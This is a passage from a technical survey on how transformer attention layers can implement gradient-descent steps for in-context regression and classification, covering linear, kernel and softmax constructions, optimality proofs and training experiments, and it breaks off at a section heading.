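They also plotted the attention maps of a two-layer model trained with unlabelled examples. Unlabelled tokens attend to labelled ones in the first layer, and placeholders attend to the updated unlabelled tokens in the second, as the two-layer rule requires. In the first layer, the placeholders again attend to the labelled examples of all the other classes, so the trained network seems to combine the two-layer rule with the inverted form of averaging.

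There are also more general reasons to be cautious when interpreting attention maps. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that process nested brackets, a task whose textbook solution tracks the open brackets with a stack. They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with many different attention patterns, including uniform attention. In their experiments, networks with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show the stack-like pattern that the textbook solution suggests. Even a clear attention map can mislead, because it is compatible with several computations.

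*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) uses maps only to list the mechanisms that could explain each head. It then uses causal interventions to decide between them, replacing a head's learned attention with the idealised pattern that a hypothesis predicts and measuring whether the network's error rises. The same test would suit the HyperTransformer. One could force each placeholder to attend equally to all examples of the other classes and check whether accuracy holds. If it did, the small fluctuations in the learned maps would be unimportant. Replacing the head's output with the negated average of those examples would test the inversion itself. The labels produced on an unbalanced support set, like the five-point one but with at least three classes, could then distinguish ordinary prototypes, inverted averages and class sums.

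## A gradient step on squared error in linear attention

The idea that in-context learning is gradient descent became widely known through *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), which first appeared in December 2022. Zhmoginov and Vladymyrov, who had built the HyperTransformer, also worked on this paper. Its model has no separate CNN because the attention layer itself makes the prediction. The paper studies linear regression, where labels are numbers, instead of classification, and refers readers to *HyperTransformer* for the classification case.

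Von Oswald and colleagues called the trained networks "mesa-optimizers", meaning networks that run an optimisation process. They hypothesised that in-context learning in language models arises in a similar way, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of it. Later proofs confirmed the main finding for one linear layer and simple data, and showed that it depends heavily on both the architecture and the data.

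### The construction

In each regression task, a hidden matrix turns inputs $x_i$ into labels $y_i$, and the learner must infer it from $n$ support examples. There is no embedding network, so the inputs take the place of the embeddings $z_i$. A linear model predicts $Wx$, and its squared-error loss is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One gradient step of size $\alpha$ from starting weights $W_0$ changes the weights by

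$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

To reproduce this step with attention, keep the earlier token layout, here $[x_i, y_i]$ for a support example, but let the query example's token be $[x, -W_0 x]$, which is simply $[x, 0]$ if the starting weights are zero. The matrices are

$$W^K = W^Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\alpha}{n} I$$

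where $P$ multiplies the head's output. The key and query matrices copy the inputs, so the attention score of a support example is $x_i^\top x$. The value is $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the starting model's error on that example. The layer therefore adds $-\Delta W x$ to the label part of the query example's token, which becomes $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$. Reversing the sign gives the prediction of the updated model.

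The reversed sign is useful because the same layer also changes each support label from $y_i$ to $y_i - \Delta W x_i$, which subtracts the step's contribution to the prediction. The next layer can then take another step on what remains. A parallel construction by Akyürek and colleagues needed several layers, including MLPs, for a single step.

### Writing weights and voting on labels

With zero starting weights, the regrouping shown earlier for linear attention gives two ways to compute the prediction:

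$$\Big(\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\, x \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

The left side multiplies the query example by a weight matrix built from the support set. The right side sums the support labels, each weighted by the inner product of its input with the query example. In linear attention, building a classifier's weights and applying them to the query is therefore the same computation as taking a weighted vote over the support labels.

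Suppose the support inputs are $(1, 0)$ with label 2 and $(0, 1)$ with label −1, and the step size is 2. The gradient step produces the weights $(2, -1)$, which give 3 for the query $(1, -1)$. The vote weights the labels by 1 and −1, which also gives $2 \cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot(-1) = 3$. The second label counts with the opposite sign because its input has a negative inner product with the query.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this identity to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. They apply it to ordinary training, where a linear layer's output after any number of gradient steps equals the output of its initial weights plus linear attention over all the inputs it has processed. The values are the error signals from training, which equal the labels, up to scaling, only for a squared-error step from zero weights. Any linear attention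 head builds temporary weights, but in the construction above the values are the errors of a regression model, so the update lowers that model's loss.

The equality does not hold with softmax attention. In the small example, softmax gives the two labels weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the prediction is 1.64 instead of 3. Doubling the query example to $(2, -2)$ doubles the linear prediction to 6, but the softmax prediction only rises to 1.95. It cannot exceed 2, the largest label, because it is a weighted average of the labels. Multiplying the output by a constant would not restore the equality, because the output still would not double when the input does.

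Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove that with Gaussian inputs centred on zero, softmax attention approaches linear attention as the number of examples grows. This happens because weighting a Gaussian by an exponential only shifts its mean, by an amount proportional to the query vector. In their regression experiments, linear attention had the lower error throughout, but the difference shrank as prompts grew. Few-shot classification meets neither condition, because the support set is small and its classes typically form separate clusters.

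### One trained layer and one gradient step

To test whether training finds the construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each task had ten support examples, with ten-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in each coordinate and labels that were single numbers without noise. Each training step used 2,048 new tasks and minimized only the squared error on the query example. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero weights, using the step size that worked best across 10,000 tasks.

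Both reached a loss of about 0.2, which is poor for this task. Ten noise-free examples determine ten unknown weights exactly, so least squares would reach zero. With inputs like these, though, even the best single gradient step leaves about half the error of always guessing zero. The poor result makes the match more informative, because any two methods that solved the tasks perfectly would agree, however they worked.

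On 10,000 further tasks, the two models also made nearly the same individual predictions. Both models are linear in the query example, so the derivative of a prediction with respect to the query is the weight vector the model computes from the support set. By the end of training, the two models' weight vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were only a small distance apart.

Matching outputs can come from different computations, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained attention weights with the constructed ones. The output depends only on the matrix products $W^{K\top}W^Q$ and $PW^V$, and doubling one while halving the other doesn't change it. After correcting for this scale, they found that the trained products looked the same as the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two sets had the same loss as either, which would be unlikely if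 the two layers worked in different ways.

The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs outside the training range. A step size that suits inputs between −1 and 1 is too big for larger inputs, so gradient descent's loss rises steeply there, and the trained layer's loss rose with it. Both updates diverged when applied repeatedly at full size, but at three quarters of that size they lowered the loss steadily over 50 repetitions. The match depended on varied training data, failing when training cycled through only 128 tasks and becoming almost perfect with a few thousand.

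### Deeper networks and more realistic ones

Stacking the construction gives one gradient step per layer, but trained stacks did better than the same number of plain steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_i$$

The columns of $X$ are the support inputs, and $\gamma$ is learned in training. The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. A step size small enough for the widest direction makes little progress in the narrowest. If the spread in one direction is $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$), the transformation changes it to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. In tasks with 25 examples, the spreads ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7, and training a two-layer network gave a $\gamma$ of about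 0.1. With this $\gamma$, the transformed spreads lie between 0.1 and 1.5, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest drops from about 80 to about 16.

The two-layer network applied the same layer twice, and both its weights and its outputs matched those of GD++. A network with five separate layers also gave nearly the same outputs as GD++, with a loss close to zero, but averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss. The evidence for deeper networks with separate layers therefore comes mostly from their outputs.

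Changes that brought the layer closer to a standard transformer made it match gradient descent less closely. A single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step, while two heads came much closer. For a small attention score $a$, $\exp(a)$ is about $1 + a$, so a softmax head returns roughly the linear result plus an unwanted constant, which a second head can subtract. The trained weights of the two heads showed this kind of cancellation. Layer normalisation also reduced performance and agreement with gradient descent.

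An MLP placed before the attention layer extends the result by turning inputs into features, on which the layer can then take its gradient step. Few-shot classification with a fixed embedding has the same arrangement. On tasks where the labels followed sine curves, such a network closely resembled one trained to do well after an explicit gradient step on its last layer.

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that results of this kind assume linear regression tasks and ready-made pairs of input and label. Von Oswald and colleagues had partly addressed the second assumption by training a two-layer network on inputs and labels in alternating positions. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next token,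 which suggests that this layer copies labels to their inputs and the second layer takes the step. Training took about ten times as long as before and succeeded only when the first layer used softmax.

### When one gradient step is optimal

Two sets of proofs from 2023 explain why training one linear layer leads to a gradient step. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume that the inputs and the hidden weights both come from a standard Gaussian distribution, with equal variance in every direction, and that the labels contain Gaussian noise. They prove that any single linear attention layer with the lowest possible expected loss predicts

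$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x$$

for one particular positive $\eta$. This is one gradient step from zero. The best predictor overall would be ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix that depends on the support inputs, which a single linear layer cannot do. Since the data have no preferred direction, the best remaining option is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$.

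The optimal layer still takes a gradient step on linear regression when the labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, as long as neither rotating the inputs nor reversing the labels' signs changes the distribution of functions. A trained layer's gradient step therefore reflects the limits of the layer and the symmetry of the inputs more than the relation between inputs and labels.

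Unequal input variances do change the optimum. With many examples, a plain step from zero gives a weight vector close to a multiple of $\Sigma w$, where $w$ holds the true weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out. If the inputs have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, the step exaggerates the first weight fourfold relative to the second. Preconditioned gradient descent corrects this with a matrix $A$ that rescales the step in each direction:

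$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(A x_i)^\top x$$

In attention, $A$ is part of the product of the key and query matrices, so training can learn it, but it stays the same for every prompt after that. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the best $A$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ if the hidden weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, a covariance that makes every direction contribute equally to the labels.

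Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, assume instead that the hidden weights have equal variance in all directions and that the labels contain no noise. If the inputs are Gaussian with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their principal axes, an optimal layer rescales the $j$-th axis by

$$a_j = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

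With unlimited examples, this factor is $1/\lambda_j$, so variances of 4 and 1 give factors of 0.25 and 1. With two examples, the factors are about 0.12 and 0.25, which are smaller and closer together. The second term in the denominator shrinks the step when examples are few. If all ten variances are 1 and there are ten examples, the factor is 10/21, less than half its value of 1 with unlimited examples.

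These theorems identify the best weights but don't show whether training reaches them. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does for one linear layer on Gaussian regression tasks, if training starts from suitable weights and takes infinitesimally small steps. The guarantees are weaker for several layers. Ahn and colleagues prove that with two layers, equal input variances and restricted weights, an optimal network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For deeper networks, they show only that preconditioned gradient descent corresponds to weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. In their experiments, though, three-layer networks reached almost zero loss, with matrices close to a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

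Zhang and colleagues find that the trained layer handles several kinds of new task but fails when the input variances change, because its fixed preconditioner still corrects for the old variances. Training a single linear layer on prompts with many different variances does not solve the problem. Larger transformers with softmax and MLPs were more robust in their experiments.

### From numbers to class labels

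The labels in the construction can also be one-hot class labels. Starting from zero, a gradient step on squared error then gives class $c$ the score

$$s_c = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i \in S_c} x_i^\top x$$

This is the same class sum as in a cross-entropy step from a neutral start, apart from terms that are equal for all classes. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) derives the cross-entropy version directly for linear attention. In the four-point example used for the HyperTransformer, a squared-error step of size 1 gives scores of 0.39 for A and 0.27 for B, while the cross-entropy step gave 0.06 and −0.06. A scores 0.12 higher than B in both cases, so a softmax gives the same probabilities.

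The two losses agree here only because every class starts with the same probability. In later steps, the squared-error update depends on $y_i - W x_i$ and the cross-entropy update on $y_i - \text{softmax}(W x_i)$, which can point in opposite directions. Suppose a support example of class A has scores of 3 for A and 0 for B. Under squared error, A's score is above its target of 1, so the update lowers it. Under cross-entropy, the softmax gives A a probability of 95%, which is still below the target of 1, so the update raises A's score slightly. A second cross-entropy step also requires applying a softmax to the scores of each support example, which linear attention alone cannot do.

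The optimality theorems also do not carry over to classification, even for the first step. They assume that training minimizes squared error and that positive and negative labels are equally likely. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, and one-hot labels are never negative. A layer trained to classify might still learn a gradient step, but the regression results do not establish this.

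## One gradient step on cross-entropy in linear and softmax attention

The regression results don show what happens when the loss changes to cross-entropy, or what the softmax in ordinary attention does. Dragutinović and colleagues address both questions with three constructions, for linear attention, kernel attention and softmax attention, each of which takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. They then train single attention layers on an artificial classification task and compare them with the constructions.

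### From inner products to kernels

The constructions use the same token layout as the regression case, but with one-hot labels, and the classifier starts from zero weights. For linear attention, the cross-entropy step gives the class sums found earlier. A softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities. It acts on the layer's output, not on the attention weights, which are still raw inner products.

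A classifier of this kind can only draw flat boundaries between classes. The standard remedy is to replace each input $x$ with a longer list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as products of its coordinates, and to train a linear classifier on those. Nothing in the derivation of the gradient changes, so the first step from zero gives class $c$ the score

$$s_c = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i\in S_c} \varphi(x_i)^\top \varphi(x) = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i\in S_c} k(x_i, x)$$

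where the kernel $k$ is the inner product of two feature lists. The features appear only inside $k$, so the network never has to compute them, and there can even be infinitely many. An attention layer takes this kernel gradient step if its attention weights are $k(x_i, x)$ instead of $x_i^\top x$.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, had already proved the corresponding result for regression with squared error. Each layer in their construction takes one kernel gradient step. They also study labels that come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose kernel sets how correlated its values are at any two points. They show that the best kernel for the attention layers is then that same kernel, and that with it the predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of layers grows. Dragutinović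 and colleagues extend the single step to cross-entropy.

### The step size in softmax attention

Softmax attention is not a kernel, because the weight of one support example depends on all the others. The third construction therefore needs some algebra. It starts from the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x_i, x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Multiplying out the square splits the kernel into three factors:

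$$k(x_i, x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_i^\top x}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The last factor is what a softmax head computes before it normalises. The middle one depends only on the query example. If all support examples have length one, the first factor is also the same for all of them, and both constants cancel when the head divides by the sum of the weights:

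$$a_i = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top x/\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j^\top x/\sigma^2)} = \frac{k(x_i, x)}{\sum_j k(x_j, x)}$$

Let the value and output matrices multiply the labels by a constant $\rho$. The layer then gives class $c$ the score

$$s_c = \rho\sum_{i\in S_c} a_i = \frac{\alpha(x)}{n}\sum_{i\in S_c} k(x_i, x), \qquad \alpha(x) = \frac{\rho}{\tfrac1n\sum_j k(x_j, x)}$$

This is a kernel gradient step whose step size is $\rho$ divided by the average similarity between the query example and the support set. The step is therefore smaller when a larger share of the support examples are close to the query.

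Ordinary gradient descent uses one step size to produce a single classifier for all queries, whereas here each query has its own step size. But the step size multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number, so it changes only the confidence of the prediction. At a given kernel width, softmax attention therefore always chooses the same class as a kernel step with a fixed step size.

The derivation needs equal lengths only for the support examples, since the query's length cancels. Suppose the query is $(1, 0)$ and the support examples are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$, with $\sigma = 1$. The Gaussian kernel gives nearly all the weight to $(1, 0)$, which equals the query. Softmax attention gives 88% of the weight to $(3, 3)$, because the longer vector has a larger inner product with the query. The layer still takes a kernel gradient step, because $\exp(x_i^\top x/\sigma^2)$ is itself a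 valid kernel. Cheng and colleagues used this exponential kernel and noted that softmax attention differs from it only by the normalising factor. The unit-length assumption is therefore needed for the kernel to be Gaussian, so that similarity depends on distance. Dragutinović and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to layer normalisation, which gives vectors a common length, though learned factors then rescale their coordinates.

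A softmax layer of this form has two effective parameters. The key and query matrices set the kernel width, and the value and output matrices set $\rho$, the constant in the step size. Linear attention has only one, because scaling the inner products has the same effect as scaling the labels.

### Narrow and wide kernels

The kernel width determines how many support examples influence a prediction. Take four support examples on the unit circle. Measured from the query, the two examples of class A lie at 10° and 100°, and the two of class B at 30° and 40°. The closest example belongs to A, but B is closer on average. The attention on each class depends on the width as follows:

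| $\sigma^2$ | Attention on A | Attention on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

The answer changes from B to A at a $\sigma^2$ of about 0.24. As the kernel narrows further, all the attention goes to the closest example, and the layer follows the nearest-neighbour rule by copying that example's label.

Training can reach that limit. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent on squared error drives the loss of one softmax layer to zero from a suitable starting point. The proof assumes inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, random labels of +1 or −1 that are independent of the inputs, and a training target equal to the nearest example's label. Since the labels are random, distant examples carry no information about the target, so a wide kernel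 doesn't help. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends the approach to $K$ neighbours by letting the network add intermediate results to its context over several rounds.

For a very wide kernel, $\exp(u)$ is close to $1 + u$. With equal class sizes, the scores become approximately

$$s_c \approx \frac{\rho}{N} + \frac{\rho}{N\sigma^2}\,(m_c - g)^\top x$$

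where $m_c$ is the prototype of class $c$ and $g$ is the mean of the whole support set. The first term is the same for every class. The second is the update found for the HyperTransformer with balanced classes, with step size $\rho/\sigma^2$. A wide kernel therefore ranks the classes by the inner product of the query with each prototype, as linear attention does. The attention differs very little between classes, so a confident prediction requires a large $\rho$. In the example, 90% confidence in B takes a $\rho$ of about 112 at $\sigma^2 = 10$, while 90% confidence in A takes only about 5 at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

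The link to class averaging depends on how balanced the classes are. If class $c$ has $n_c$ of the $n$ support examples, the first term is $\rho\, n_c/n$ instead of $\rho/N$. As the kernel widens, the second term shrinks but the first does not, so with a wide enough kernel the predicted class is always the largest one.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) argue in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* that a softmax layer trained on regression tasks mainly learns the width. They prove that the best width shrinks when the labels change faster across the input space or there are more examples, and grows when the labels are noisier. In their experiments, a layer trained on linear functions predicted cosine functions well if both changed equally fast. A layer trained on cosines that changed ten times faster or slower than the test functions did badly. Linear attention cannot adjust this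 way because scaling the inner products leaves the relative weights of the examples unchanged.

Dragutinović and colleagues object that this theory does not cover classification, where labels jump at the boundary between classes instead of changing at a limited rate. But classification has a similar trade-off, because a wide kernel includes examples from across the boundary and a narrow one uses little of the support set.

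Softmax and linear attention can also behave differently on clustered data, even with unlimited examples. Boursier and Boyer showed that softmax attention becomes linear on very long prompts if the inputs form a single Gaussian cluster. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) extends the analysis to several clusters. If the clusters have the same shape, the output of a softmax head is a linear function of the query plus a weighted average of the cluster centres, with more weight on the centres that match the query. Linear attention combines the clusters in the same proportions for every query.

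### Training on hidden class vectors

To find out whether training produces these rules, Dragutinović and colleagues designed tasks in which the classes are regions of a sphere. For each task, they draw five new class vectors at random from the unit sphere, which the network never receives. Each point on the sphere belongs to the class whose vector is nearest. The main runs use five dimensions and 100 support examples, 20 from each class. The class sizes are equal so that the network cannot succeed by predicting the most common label.

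The prototype rule would make no errors if its prototypes were the hidden class vectors. But the regions are irregular, so the average of a class's examples generally points in a somewhat different direction from its class vector. With 20 examples per class, the support set is much larger than in the image tasks described earlier.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear attention for 200,000 steps and softmax attention for two million, using 2,048 new tasks at each step. For the constructed rules, they searched for the step size and kernel width that gave the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks. They then measured how far the trained layer and the rule differed in their predicted probabilities and in their sensitivities, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query. On 512 separate contexts, they also compared the loss, the probability of the correct class, and the entropy, which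 measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes.

Linear attention closely matched one gradient step on every measure. The sensitivities ended up pointing in almost the same direction, and the values for individual contexts were nearly equal. This held in two, three and ten dimensions. The softmax layer matched its construction about as well in the main runs. Agreement on loss and entropy is a stricter test than agreement on accuracy, because two classifiers can choose the same classes with very different confidence.

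In a three-dimensional run, the trained matrices also had the form predicted by the construction, and Dragutinović and colleagues read off its two parameters, $\rho = 7.15$ and $\sigma^2 \approx 0.09$. The constructed rule reproduced the trained layer's predictions with these values, but clearly differed from them with $\rho = 5$ and $\sigma^2 \approx 0.11$.

That is a fairly narrow kernel. If 100 examples were spread evenly over an ordinary sphere, their combined kernel weight would equal that of four or five examples exactly at the query. The trained layer in three dimensions is therefore closer to a vote among a few neighbours than to a comparison with class averages. In two dimensions, where examples lie closer together, training produced an even narrower kernel. In higher dimensions, most examples are nearly at right angles to the query and few are close to it, so the learned kernel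 was wider and $\rho$ was larger.

In ten dimensions, the trained layer and the constructed rule still differed somewhat, apparently because training had not finished. The best $\rho$ found in the search was about 8,000, close to the upper end of the search range. After six million steps, $\rho$ had still not settled at any of the four learning rates tried, although the loss and accuracy curves looked flat. This may be because predictions under the wide-kernel formula depend almost entirely on the ratio $\rho/\sigma^2$, so $\rho$ and $\sigma^2$ can grow together with hardly any effect on the loss. Gabet and colleagues prove that, for a softmax head that separates two Gaussian classes, the loss can similarly approach its minimum while one parameter grows without limit and another shrinks to zero, although they do not show that training follows such a path.

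### Which part of softmax attention helps

Softmax attention did better than linear attention in the harder versions of the task. In two dimensions, the linear layer had trouble with classes that occupied short, crowded arcs of the circle. Even if the query coincided with a support example, the layer could predict a different class that had many examples nearby.

The softmax layer has two possible advantages: a kernel width fitted to the task and a step size that depends on the query. Dragutinović and colleagues separated the effects of the two by comparing four classifiers in two dimensions, with support sets of different sizes.

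| Classifier | Width fitted to the task | Step size depends on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | no | no |
| Softmax attention with $\sigma^2$ fixed at 1 | no | yes |
| Kernel gradient step with tuned parameters | yes | no |
| Softmax attention | yes | yes |

Fixing the width removed most of the benefit of softmax. The tuned kernel step had about the same accuracy as full softmax attention but a higher loss, because its confidence fitted individual queries less well.

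The algebra explains much of this result. The step size affects only the confidence, so any difference in accuracy among the three kernel classifiers must come from the kernel. A $\sigma^2$ of 1 is a poor choice on a circle, since an example on the opposite side from the query still gets 14% of the weight of one that coincides with it. Dragutinović and colleagues deliberately did not pick a good width for this test. The test shows that the width matters a great deal, but it underestimates what the variable step size could add at a better width.

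To see the effect of the step size, they took 3,996 contexts with both crowded and sparse regions and placed the query in one or the other. The best step size was lower in crowded regions, which means no fixed step size is best for both. All classes have the same number of examples, so a crowded region usually contains several small classes, and a query there is harder to classify.

A small example shows how normalising helps. Suppose one query has 20 close neighbours, 12 from A and 8 from B, and another has two, both from A. If each neighbour adds 0.5 to its class's score, the classifier predicts A with 88% confidence for the first query and 73% for the second. Normalising the votes, with a $\rho$ of 4, changes these to 69% and 98%, which is more sensible when the labels contain no errors.

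But normalising also discards information about how much evidence there is. Twenty neighbours that all belong to A would give the same 98% as two. If some labels were wrong, two agreeing neighbours should count for less than twenty, and a fixed step size would reflect that. The advantage of the variable step size may therefore depend on this task having error-free labels and balanced classes.

Regression experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest the same. With labels drawn from a Gaussian process, three-layer softmax attention predicted better than the same attention without normalisation when there were six or more examples. With six examples and at least five layers, the version without normalisation predicted better. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax attention gets more out of each layer but uses the examples less efficiently.

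### Attending to the most distant examples

Dragutinović and colleagues found that in a minority of runs, the layer learned a different rule, which they call elimination. Instead of selecting nearby examples and copying their labels, it attended most to the examples furthest from the query and subtracted their labels from the scores. Elimination was more common when there were few classes.

In the formula, elimination reverses the signs of the inner products and of $\rho$. In the wide-kernel approximation these reversals cancel, so selection and elimination give the same predictions while the attention is nearly uniform. Training starts from very small weights, which make the attention nearly uniform, so chance plausibly decides whether a run learns selection or elimination.

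The number of classes matters once the attention becomes sharp. With two class vectors, the boundary between the classes passes through the centre of the sphere, so the point opposite the query always belongs to the other class. Ruling out the most distant example's class is then as reliable as copying the nearest example's label. With five classes, ruling out that class still leaves four candidates. Ruling out classes in this way resembles the inverted averaging that the HyperTransformer's attention maps suggested.

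Sharp elimination is not a kernel gradient step, because its weights would require each example to have a negative similarity to itself, and the inner product of a feature vector with itself cannot be negative. It can still be treated as a vote in which every label counts against its class.

### Limits of the single-layer experiments

All of these results come from one attention layer with one head and no MLP or layer normalisation. The layer receives each input already paired with its label and has no embedding to learn. The task also treats all directions and all classes alike. This symmetry makes the constructed matrices a natural solution, so there was little left to learn beyond the kernel width, $\rho$ and the signs. In a language model, the useful similarities would depend on particular features of the text, and other layers could change the result.

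Dragutinović and colleagues also added an MLP after the attention layer and reused a limited number of sets of class vectors, so that the network could also memorise them. With 16 sets, accuracy on entirely new sets rose and then fell, while accuracy on the familiar ones kept improving. The attention weights resembled a noisy version of the softmax construction around the peak, but no longer did by the end of training. With 512 or 2,048 sets, the ability to learn new classes from context lasted longer. A network can therefore learn such a rule and lose it later in training, even though its architecture hasn't changed.

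### A gradient step or a vote

The kernel gradient step from zero adds up the support labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the query, so it is also a similarity-weighted vote, as in linear attention. Because the two descriptions give the same formula, comparing outputs or trained weights cannot distinguish them, and the close match in the experiments supports both equally. The match also does not show which loss the step reduces, since the first step from zero gives the same probabilities for squared error as for cross-entropy.

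The softmax normalisation fits more easily with a vote. Matching networks had it from the start, while gradient descent can only accommodate it by changing the step size for every query. *Test-time regression* (2025) derives the formula with no gradient step at all. Suppose one wants a single label vector $\mu$ that fits the support labels as well as possible, with nearby examples counting most:

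$$\min_{\mu}\; \sum_i k(x_i, x)\,\lVert y_i - \mu\rVert^2$$

The exact solution is the weighted average $\sum_i a_i y_i$. If the vectors have length one, this is the output of softmax attention before scaling by $\rho$. It is also the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, on which Collins and colleagues base their analysis. So the layer that takes one gradient step on a classification problem also exactly solves a small regression problem around the query. Zhang and Cao (2026) show in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* that softmax can also have a more natural role in gradient descent. Each of their layers takes one normalised gradient step on an exponential loss.

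Only a network with at least two steps can show whether attention is following the gradient or repeating a vote. On cross-entropy, the second gradient step multiplies each support example by $y_i - p_i$, the error that remains after the first. If the first step gives an example's correct class a probability of 95%, the second step raises that class's score by only 0.05 times the example's similarity to the query. If the first step gives it 10%, the factor is 0.9. A repeated vote would count both labels in full.

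## Several gradient steps on cross-entropy

After the first gradient step on cross-entropy, the class probabilities differ between support examples, and the second step depends on them. A network that implements several steps must therefore compute how well the current classifier fits each support example within one forward pass.

### The second step on four points

In the balanced four-point example, one step of size 1 gives class A the weights $(0.3, -0.15)$ and class B the weights $(-0.3, 0.15)$. The next step weights each support example by its residual, which is one minus the probability of its correct class. After the first step, the classifier assigns the support examples the following probabilities.

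| Support example | Class | Weight in the first step | Probability of the correct class after it | Weight in the second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | A | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| $(0, 1)$ | B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The two poorly fitted examples now count about 20% more than the other two, so the update no longer consists of plain class averages. It adds $(0.227, -0.113)$ to the weights of A, and the probability of A for the query $(0.6, 0.8)$ rises from 53% to 55%. Repeating the first step unchanged would have raised it to 56%.

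But no query changes class. These four points happen to be arranged symmetrically, so the second step points in the same direction as the first and only makes the classifier more confident.

The version with a second copy of $(0, 1)$ has no such symmetry. The first step assigned the query to B because the duplicate added to B's total. With a step size of 4, the residuals after that step are 0.15 for each copy of $(0, 1)$ and 0.38 for $(0.8, 0.6)$. The second step therefore depends much more on the A example, and the query's logits become 0.023 for A and −0.023 for B. The answer changes to A, with or without a bias. With a step size of 1 and no bias, the same change takes seven steps. If each step simply repeated the first vote, the duplicate would keep its full weight and the answer would stay B.

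### Why another self-attention layer is not enough

The regression construction keeps its residuals up to date by subtracting each layer's contribution from the stored labels. This doesn't work for the cross-entropy residual $y_i - p_i$, because $p_i$ is a softmax of the example's class scores. The value an attention head reads from a token is linear in the token's content, so it can't include this softmax. The head's own softmax doesn't directly help either, because it normalizes over positions in the sequence rather than over the classes for one example.

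Softmax attention is better suited to the exponential loss that Zhang and Cao use. Take two classes with labels of +1 and −1, and let the margin $m_i$ be the label times the classifier's score. The loss is the sum of $\exp(-m_i)$, and dividing its gradient by the loss gives each support example the weight

$$\frac{\exp(-m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-m_j)}$$

This is a softmax over the support examples, which an attention head can compute if each token holds the input multiplied by its label. Poorly fitted examples again get more weight. After the first step on the four points, they would have about 35% more than the others, compared with 20% under cross-entropy. The obstacle therefore comes from combining ordinary attention with the cross-entropy loss, not from repeating gradient steps.

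### An approximation from 2023

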